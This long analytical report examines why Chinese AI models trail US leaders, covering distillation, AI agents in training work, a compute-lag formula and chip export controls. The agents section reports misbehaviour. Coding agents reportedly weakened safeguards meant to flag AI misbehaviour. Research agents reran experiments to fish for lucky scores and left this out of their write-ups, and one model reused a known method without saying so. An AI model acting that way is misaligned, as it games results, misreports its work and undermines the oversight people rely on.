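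China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to its own science, according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026). Chinese officials had answered differently in private when American officials raised the subject at a July meeting in Chengdu. They defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The Reuters account of the meeting, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), relies on one American official.

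Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American laboratories use it on their own models. The companies' terms of service restrict using it to build competing products, and the agencies object to the scale and the deception.

#### How much of the narrow gap does it explain?

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

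Moonshot AI makes the strongest open-weight model, but Anthropic attributed fewer exchanges with Claude to it (3.4 million) than to Alibaba (28.8 million) or MiniMax (13 million). If distillation were the main reason, we might expect the companies that did the most of it to have the best models. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek-AI, which Lambert considers too few to matter. He estimates that the exchanges of MiniMax and Moonshot AI came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, which could noticeably improve the later stages of training. But the counts cover only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected, over different periods, so they are a poor guide to the total.

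The timing doesn't fit well either. SCSP's chart, based on Epoch AI's index of model ability, shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9. The American agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024 at the latest, so most of the narrowing came before most of the alleged distillation. But earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. Just Security notes that Microsoft's researchers saw people thought to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

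Zhipu AI is unlikely to have made GLM-5.3 good at building cyberattacks by training it on Mythos Preview's answers, because Anthropic had restricted access to that model. It could have used answers from other American models, and the agencies accuse it of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Lambert similarly argues that Kimi K3, released in July, came out too soon after Fable 5 for training on that model's answers to have helped much. This contradicts the agencies' account of how Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.

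Epoch AI estimated from R1's small copies, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's reduced-size models that distillation might make a follower's compute go several times as far. If it went three times as far, for example, a tenfold shortage of compute would be equivalent to a little more than a threefold one. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and the gain was much larger on a mathematics test than on a science test.

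Many of the people commenting have an interest in the answer. The American government has defended its chip controls for years, and distillation would explain why Chinese models are good despite them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Lambert and Zyphra's developer both build models with text from other companies' models. Still, Chinese models required a great deal of engineering that distillation can't supply. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) argues that Kimi K3's narrow gap with the best American models is hard to explain without Chinese talent and resources. Distillation probably shortens the lag, especially in new areas such as software agents, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason the lag is short.

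The rest of the progress isn't necessarily home-grown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese laboratories build with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States. They put distillation in the second group, along with smuggled chips, bought training tasks and returning researchers.

### Does copying keep a follower behind?

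One argument is that followers who copy will never lead, because a student model can't start learning until its teacher model is available, by which time the leader is training its next model. Epoch AI accepts that distillation and imitation mainly help followers catch up, and that overtaking needs new ideas. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science official, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

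But a student model can outperform its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, and credits this largely to good distillation from Opus. What developers do with the student after distillation matters at least as much as what it copied from the teacher.

Copying also gives engineers practice. A team that distils a model has to find good questions, recognise bad answers and, often, work out why the student got worse. Lambert reports that a teacher's answers sometimes harm the student for no obvious reason, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected to be useful. Teams learn such things by trial and error, much as Glasgow's physicists learned to measure sapphire. Soviet physicists gained similar practice by copying the American atomic bomb, and then moved on to the hydrogen bomb faster than the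 Americans had.

DeepSeek-AI is the best evidence that a laboratory accused of copying can also invent. It developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm that many of R1's imitators adopted. Instella-MoE uses a version of a DeepSeek-AI design that reduces the computing resources needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the earlier ones. American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

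Zyphra's developer expects little damage if the copying stopped, because American laboratories already pay human experts to write worked solutions and Chinese ones could do the same. Distilling a model is cheaper and quicker. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. Neither prediction has been properly tested.

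The argument that copying is a trap is strongest for groups that only copy. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned in their paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. The project gave them practice in selecting data and adapting a model, but none in pretraining one. Laboratories such as DeepSeek-AI and Moonshot AI use distilled text in one stage of training and run the other stages themselves, so they get practice in those stages too.

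## Whether AI agents can replace experienced training staff

A follower can use a stronger model to do engineering work, as well as to supply answers for distillation. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing errors. If a follower can buy an agent that writes training code, monitors runs and diagnoses failures, it needs fewer people with experience of that work. Training skill would then become a product that anyone with money can buy, as the skill of PCR technicians with "golden hands" did.

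The argument that AI agents can replace experienced training staff assumes that training is mostly software work. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes AI research as largely optimising complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces, and argues that much of this is software engineering. The open training records partly support that view. A few lines of QK-Norm code rescued Marin's run. An agent could write them in seconds, but it would also have to recognise that the run needed them. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

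### What agents do at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish work from its researchers without a person stepping in.

| Task | Period | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |
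| Research tasks that would take a person two to four hours | October | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | October | 35%, up from 13% in March |

Monitoring is the closest of these to the skill that experienced staff bring. Agents with a 79 percent success rate would do most of a follower's routine watching, but this would save little in wages, since one person kept Marin's run going on most days. The 21 percent of tasks that agents fail matter more. If agents had failed at the same rate on the 40 rollbacks in the largest K2-Horizon run, they would have mishandled about eight. The real number could be higher, because routine alarms are easier to handle than the incidents that end in a rollback. Someone has to notice these mistakes, and an inexperienced team is the least likely to do so.

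A follower can train a model without writing code to serve it, so the 25 percent figure is less directly relevant. But serving code and the code for a large training run both have to run fast on particular chips, so the low figure may mean that agents would also struggle with the parts of training that depend most on hardware.

OpenAI's estimates may not apply to newcomers. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If so, part of the rise from 23 to 46 percent reflects people learning which tasks to hand over, which a newcomer would also have to learn. OpenAI's researchers also know their own systems well, and nobody has published the success rate of the same agents when used by a team that has never trained a large model.

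Price is another limit. At list prices, OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, and the 90th-percentile researcher's at $23,000. The median comes to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own agents, but a follower who buys the same service might.

Staff had mixed views of AI agents. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. But interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate important pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. So agents may already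 be moving beyond routine engineering.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. It estimated that share at 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude itself produced some of the ratings. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. That engineer could be less experienced than before, but would still need to check the repair before approving it. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI systems.

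### Inventing a method, and copying one

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI tested a harder ability. They asked two agents to invent a post-training method better than a strong existing one, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop, with the equivalent of 3,000 hours of computing on a single chip and no internet access.

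OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed at first to achieve 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and left out gains that didn't come from the method. Even this improvement seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Owen (2026), the longer version of the study, reports 2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

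Both agents also repeated almost identical training runs to get a better-looking score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, since these failures looked like successes, whereas a PCR machine that fails usually gives a visibly bad result. This is the most serious problem for a follower that hopes to do without veterans, because telling a real improvement from a lucky one is one of the skills it would lack.

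The experiment covers one method and two models, and a follower doesn't have to invent anything to catch up. An additional test is closer to a follower's situation. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper in training, and Fable 5 was given the paper's full text in a separate run. None of the three matched the original result. Astra came closest by partially reimplementing SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly.

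Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. The result resembles Collins's finding about laser builders, but it is weaker evidence because the agents were told to find a new method and may not have tried their hardest to copy the old one. Agents from late 2026 might also do better.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of agents use tasks whose answers are easy to check. In its two case studies on unpublished research questions, agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Pretraining falls somewhere between easily checked tasks and open-ended research. The final loss is easy to check, but it is hard to tell whether an odd benchmark score comes from test questions leaking into the training data, bad shuffling or a weak model.

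On this evidence, agents can already replace many of the staff a lab trying to catch up would need to carry out the work, but not yet the person who judges whether the agents' results can be trusted.

### Learning unspoken rules from what experts do

Agents are weakest at the skills that people rarely write down. A model might learn such a skill by watching experts instead of reading their descriptions of what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), Cho, Funk and colleagues tried this with mathematics tutoring.

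Cho and colleagues used 700 exchanges between tutors and primary-school pupils. Each ended with a pupil's mistake and two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. OpenAI's GPT-4o read such exchanges and wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, the researchers also used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had based on interviews with expert tutors. People with no experience of teaching mathematics then read one of the guides, or none, and replied to five new mistakes. Each group had 85 to 99 people.

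The novices who used GPT-4o's guide came closer to the experts' scores than those who used the experts' own account. The first group improved mainly in how they talked to the pupil. GPT-4o also scored the replies for usefulness, warmth and sounding human, so the scoring might favour guidance it wrote itself. Cho and colleagues checked the scoring against experienced tutors' ratings.

The experts evidently used rules they had not mentioned in interviews. GPT-4o recovered details the experts had not recognised as important, as the camera did with the technician who started her timer late. Once the rules were written down, they could spread as text.

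Cho and colleagues studied tutoring, which is very different from model training, and the method needs conditions that training rarely meets. A tutor's reply is short, hundreds of other replies are available for comparison, and each mistake has both a novice's and an expert's answer. A large training run contains a few dozen hard decisions, each depending on the last, and nobody learns what would have happened if the engineers had decided differently. The method should work best where engineers make many small, separate judgements. Marking bad training text is work of this kind, as Microsoft's classifiers show. The method should work poorly for decisions such as when to give up on a design.

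GPT-4o's guide helped because the model had examples of expert behaviour to read. Most examples of experts training frontier models are in the private logs of the leading laboratories.

### Why automation could widen the lead

Leading AI companies may gain more from agents than followers do. *When AI starts writing itself* says that companies stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating first, and the leaders have better agents than the ones they sell. They can also let those agents read years of internal records, including failed experiments that published reports leave out, while a follower's agent has to work from the published reports.

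The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores on an index of well-specified tasks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

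Someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That reading no longer works once the internal models are included. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks the companies run their agents with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. The number is a loose guess, and a rival laboratory would have much more compute than an ordinary user, but a follower with the same agent can still have less compute to run it.

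METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from its followers, because METR had no comparable access to any of them. The acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included public models from all developers. METR suggests this difference could exist without a widening lead, because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". If so, Anthropic's agents were speeding up experienced staff rather than replacing them, and a company with more such staff would gain more.

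Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks that publishing these facts would help its rivals. Its concern is with secrets, because tacit knowledge cannot be written down and so cannot be redacted.

### What would separate the two arguments

The two arguments predict different lags. Suppose that a follower starts *g* months behind, that agents raise the leader's speed to *b* times the old pace, and that they raise the follower's to *a* times. After *T* months, the follower's lag in calendar time is:

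lag = *g*/*b* + *T* · (1 − *a*/*b*)

The first part of the lag shrinks because the leader now makes the same progress in less time. The second part is the lag added if agents speed up the follower less than the leader. Suppose the follower starts four months behind and the leader works for one year at 1.9 times the old pace, which is METR's figure. A follower that gets the same speed-up ends the year 2.1 months behind. One that reaches 1.4 times the old pace ends 5.3 months behind, and one with no speed-up ends 7.8 months behind.

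The public record since October 2025 doesn't yet fit either pattern well, because the measured lags have moved in both directions and leave out leaders' unreleased models. Laboratories could fix that omission by publishing, after a delay, the date on which an internal model first reached each score. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead proposes that the company report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and how it divides its compute. The share of research done by AI would help here only if followers reported it too.

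An experiment could test whether agents can replace experienced training staff. A team of veterans and a team of good programmers new to training would each carry out the same run, with and without the same agents. The agents should shrink the difference between the teams if they supply the skill that newcomers lack, but the difference should stay or grow if they mostly multiply the skill people already have.

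The closest existing project is OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark that gives agents open training projects and compares their results with the recipe the human developers used. One of its tasks, from Marin, takes 18,432 Nvidia H100 chip-hours per run. Training Meta's OPT-175B in 2022 took about 1.4 million chip-hours on older chips. An agent could therefore beat the human recipe on the Marin task without encountering the problems that appear only in very large runs. The benchmark also doesn't include teams of novices.

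## Estimating the delay from know-how apart from compute

The best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the frontier on most measures. Some of that lag would remain even if followers knew everything the leaders know, because most followers have fewer chips. A short formula gives a rough estimate of the lag due to compute, and missing know-how might explain the rest.

### The formula

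Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a method gets from a given amount of compute. If the leaders' training compute grows by a factor of *C* each year and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *A*, their effective compute grows by a factor of *C* × *A* a year. The two multiply because a method that is twice as efficient, run on twice the compute, does as well as the old method would on four times the compute.

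A follower with the same methods but only 1/*k* of the compute is where the leaders were some time ago. Its lag, *t*, is the time the leaders took to multiply their effective compute by *k*:

(*C* × *A*)^*t* = *k*, so *t* = ln *k* / ln(*C* × *A*) years

For example, if *C* = 4, *A* = 6 and a follower has a quarter of the leaders' compute, the follower trails by ln 4 / ln 24 = 1.39 / 3.18 = 0.44 years, or about five months. The table gives the lag in months for other values.

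| Follower's compute | *C* = 4, *A* = 6 | *C* = 5, *A* = 6 | *C* = 1, *A* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a half (*k* = 2) | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| a quarter (*k* = 4) | 5.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 |
| a tenth (*k* = 10) | 8.7 | 8.1 | 15.4 |
| a twentieth (*k* = 20) | 11.3 | 10.6 | 20.1 |

The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute shortage, so a follower with a twentieth of the leaders' compute is only about twice as far behind as one with a quarter.

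### How fast methods improve

The value of 6 for *A* comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used one recipe for all the sizes within a generation. On average, multiplying the compute by 2.7 added 0.168 points. They estimated that frontier models gained another 0.297 points a year that growth in compute could not explain. Gaining 0.297 points from compute alone would take about six times as much compute, so *A* is about 6.

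The estimate is rough. One Llama generation gives a value of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) implies a much lower value. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. With *C* = 5, this would lengthen the lag caused by a fourfold shortage from five months to seven. But they studied only pretraining, and their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of what the K2 Team used for its largest model.

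Some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a tenth of the compute in a small run and three-quarters in a large one. A follower with fewer chips would then gain less from the same method, so the formula would understate its compute lag. The follower might also reject a good method after testing it on models that were too small, as Microsoft's researchers nearly did with a data mixture.

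### How fast compute grows, and whether it still matters

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6. Varying the growth rate within that range barely affects the lag. Growth may slow soon, because longer training runs have accounted for about a third of it and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027.

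A bigger uncertainty is whether the best models still come from the largest training runs. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article about measuring capabilities, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶, and many used far less. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range of tests.

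Anthropic has an interest in this account, because it has been asking lawmakers to lower the compute thresholds in their AI rules. If Kaplan is right, though, *C* is close to 1 for the models that followers are trying to match. The last column of the table would then seem to apply, with lags of 9 months for a fourfold shortage and 15 months for a tenfold one.

But that column keeps *A* at 6, which is inconsistent with *C* at 1. If compute had stopped growing while methods improved at the old rate, models would have improved more slowly. Instead, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. If *C* has fallen to 1, *A* must have risen to compensate.

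The formula needs only the product of *C* and *A*, which we can get from the pace of improvement without knowing how much came from chips. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a follower with a quarter of the compute is 0.168 × ln 4 = 0.23 points behind. The frontier advanced by 0.55 points a year, so the follower trails by 0.42 years, or five months. With a tenth of the compute, it trails by a little over eight months. These lags are close to those for *C* = 4 or 5 and *A* = 6, so the first two columns of the table give better estimates of the lag than the third, even if Kaplan's description of training runs is correct.

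The same shortage causes a shorter lag when the frontier advances faster. Since April 2024 the frontier has advanced by about 0.69 points a year, which implies a lag of four months for a fourfold shortage and seven months for a tenfold one. If the whole frontier sped up as much as METR estimates that Anthropic has, the lag from a fourfold shortage would be less than three months.

There are signs of a further jump this year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI's capability index hasn't sped up nearly as much, according to 机器之心, so it is unclear how much the lower loss improves capability.

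### How much less compute followers have

The most direct estimate of *k* comes from comparing the training runs of two competing models. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb for pretraining it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in the same month, and Epoch AI guesses that it took 4 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, OpenAI used about 12 times as much compute as DeepSeek-AI, or 10 times as much with Epoch AI's slightly higher figure for R1. Neither figure for DeepSeek-AI includes the compute behind any text it took from other companies' models. The American agencies make this complaint, among others, about its stated costs.

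For 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations for Meituan's LongCat 2.0 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot AI has not disclosed how much text K3 was trained on, so the estimate assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as for LongCat. Most Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations, so K3's compute shortfall against them was at most about fourfold and could have been much smaller. The shortfall against Grok 4 was about twentyfold, but Grok 4 was no longer the leading model.

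DeepSeek-AI's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a larger shortage to investors in May 2026. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July, and *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that one of the investors confirmed it was genuine. Liang said that the world's largest models used about 800 billion weights for each token, while China's used only tens of billions. He said that training a model that large would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting chips for research. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he said DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them newly arrived. He also spoke of working with a twentieth of American compute.

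Liang may have overestimated his rivals' training compute. Training a model that uses 800 billion weights per token on 35 trillion tokens would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than most Claude models took. He could have had another company's model in mind, but Anthropic says outsiders often overestimate its training compute.

National totals also suggest a large shortage. *US vs China*, which quotes Epoch AI's count of known AI clusters in March 2025, gives 850,000 H100-equivalents for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of about 8. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The count covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The gap in capacity is wider between the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in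 Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known. These figures are a poor guide to *k* for any one model, because a country's chips also serve chatbot users and run other companies' software.

They are a better guide to how many experiments a country's laboratories can run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final run may take a fifth or less of a programme's total compute, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. K3's developers could therefore have been within a factor of four on compute for the final run but had ten or twenty times less for everything before it. A laboratory in that position tests fewer ideas and ends up with worse methods. The resulting delay would look like a lack of know-how, although more chips would reduce it.

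Liang made the same argument to his investors, saying that there was almost no gap in people between China and the United States and that the small gap that existed came from the shortage of compute. He expected China's shortage of AI talent to end within two or three years. He was raising money to buy chips at the time, so he had a reason to blame chips, but he did not expect the public to hear his remarks. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leak frustrated him and that he told prospective investors to wait.

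He also said that even if a company publishes its model and explains everything, others find it very hard to use, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters. He worried that outsiders who run DeepSeek-AI's models would get some details wrong and end up with worse results or higher costs. If running a finished model depends on such details, training one probably depends on more of them.

### Subtracting the compute lag

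The table subtracts the compute lag from five observed lags, using *C* = 5 and *A* = 6. All lags are in months.

| Follower | Observed lag | *k* | Compute lag | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 | 10 | 8.1 | −3.8 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.1 | 4 | 4.9 | −1.8 |
| Open models on private tests | 8 to 10 | 4 | 4.9 | 3.1 to 5.1 |
| Chinese laboratories, by Liang's estimates | 6 to 18 | 20 | 10.6 | −4.6 to 7.4 |
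| Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 5.8 | 1 (assumed) | 0 | 5.8 |

Liang's estimate of the lag is the range reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026). At one point in the meeting he also put the lag at two years, which would leave more than a year unexplained.

#### When time is left over

A positive remainder is what we would expect if the follower lacked know-how. We can express it as a difference in methods. If the follower needs *h* times as much compute as the leaders to reach the same capability, its lag becomes:

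*t* = (ln *k* + ln *h*) / ln(*C* × *A*)

The second part of the sum is the know-how lag. With *C* × *A* = 30, a know-how lag of two months means *h* is about 1.8, and a lag of five months means it is about 4. The tenfold gain in efficiency that Meta reported after rebuilding its research team would correspond to a lag of about eight months.

Other causes would produce the same remaining delay. Amazon may have started Ergo late, or given it far less compute than it could afford, in which case *k* was above 1. A company may also spend weeks on safety tests of a finished model before releasing it. A follower that waits to see a new method before copying it still has to complete a new training run.

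#### When the result is negative

A negative remainder means the follower is further ahead than its compute would predict. One reason is that followers can copy another company's model through distillation. If distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold compute shortage delays it by 4.2 months instead of 8.1, which is almost exactly R1's observed lag. The follower may still lack the know-how to do as well without the other company's model, so a remainder of zero or below doesn't show that know-how is plentiful.

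The follower may also have better methods, in which case *h* in the formula would be less than 1. The analyst Brendan Burke told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had found ways to cut the calculations in a model's attention step about tenfold, because they couldn't add chips as American laboratories at first did.

Or the inputs may be wrong, since R1's remainder depends on a guess about o1's compute. If o1 took four times as much compute as R1 instead of ten, the remainder changes from −3.8 months to −0.6.

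The observed lags also leave out the leaders' unreleased models, but Kaplan's charts allow a rough correction. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, an internal model from September 2026 scores 181.8, while Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by 4 December, scores 179.4. So for at least nine weeks, Anthropic had a stronger model than any it had released. If the delay was similar in July, Kimi K3's remainder rises from −1.8 months to about zero. Followers may hold models back too, which would reduce the correction.

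### The cost of failed runs

The formula assumes that every training run works. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, whatever happened before, and that each failure costs *f* months. The chance of exactly *n* failures before the first success is (1 − *s*)^*n* · *s*, and averaging over all values of *n* gives:

expected delay = *f* · (1 − *s*) / *s*

If each training run takes three months and has a 50% chance of success, a team will on average have one failed run before it succeeds, which delays it by three months. The average delay falls to about three weeks if the chance of success is 80%, and rises to nine months if it is 25%.

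The delay from failed attempts varies widely between teams. If each attempt has even odds of success, half of all teams lose nothing, a quarter lose three months and an eighth lose six. If eight equally good teams try at once, the chance that all of them fail the first time is 1 in 256. The lag of the best open-weight model depends only on the first team to succeed, so it includes almost none of this delay, while a typical follower's lag includes much more.

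Published cases suggest that experienced teams rarely lose a whole run. Meituan reported that LongCat finished without a rollback, though Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that nobody outside the company can verify this. DeepSeek-AI also reported no rollbacks for V3, and the K2 Team finished its largest model despite rollbacks. A laboratory that abandons a run has little reason to announce it, so the true success rate must be lower than these cases imply.

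The time lost per failure is also often short. Hugging Face restarted one 11-trillion-token run after a trillion tokens. The same fraction of a three-month run is about eight days. Failures waste the most time when nobody notices them until the model is finished and turns out to be weak.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can make its estimate too long or too short. A team that understands why it failed will do better next time, so its delay is shorter than the formula gives, while one that doesn't may repeat the mistake until its money runs out. A rich laboratory can also run two attempts at once. If each has an even chance of failing, this cuts the chance of losing three months from a half to a quarter. But it doubles the compute needed, so it is hardest for the followers with the fewest chips. Each failure also wastes more time as training runs get longer, and Epoch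 AI finds that the length of frontier runs grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

An observed lag already includes the time lost to any failures, so that time is part of the remainder in the table. It needs to be added separately only when forecasting how long a new follower will take.

### A range for the know-how delay

The best Chinese laboratories have money, experienced staff and about a quarter of the leaders' compute. Open models trail the leaders by four to six months on public tests. Adding about two months for models the leaders haven't released gives six to eight, and subtracting five for the difference in compute leaves one to three. So missing know-how plausibly delays such a follower by about two months, which is equivalent to needing 1.8 times as much compute for the same result.

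The plausible delay from know-how alone is zero to about seven months. The low end assumes a tenfold shortage of compute, which would explain the whole lag. The high end comes from private tests, on which open models trail by eight to ten months. A team that has never managed a large run should expect a longer delay, because failed runs and recruiting would add time.

The choice between public and private tests moves the estimate most, by about four months. Raising *k* from a fourfold to a tenfold shortage lowers it by three months. Distillation could matter as much as the choice of tests. If it makes a follower's compute go three times as far, it hides nearly four months of delay, and the follower would be about six months behind on know-how instead of two. Changing *C* from 4 to 5 moves the estimate by less than a month, so better estimates of the growth in compute would help little. It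 would help much more to know how many tokens Kimi K3 was trained on and how much compute went into the models its developers were trying to match.

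## What the estimate means for chip export controls

A strong Chinese laboratory with a quarter of the leaders' compute trails them by about five months because of that shortage. Missing know-how adds perhaps two more months, with a plausible range of zero to seven. American export controls act on the chip shortage. How long their effect lasts depends on how much of the know-how delay would remain after the laboratory got more chips, and on whether the chip shortage causes some of that delay.

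### Where the controls stand

In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences for the most powerful AI chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H100. Nvidia sold a cut-down version, the H800, until new rules in October 2023 covered that as well. In December 2024 Washington also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 report by the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that the press had reported this plan six months earlier, giving the Chinese company Huawei time to stockpile the memory.

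The diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further by restricting exports of advanced chips worldwide. Eighteen countries kept almost unlimited access, China and other countries under an American arms embargo still faced an effective ban, and most of the rest faced caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal most of it until 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

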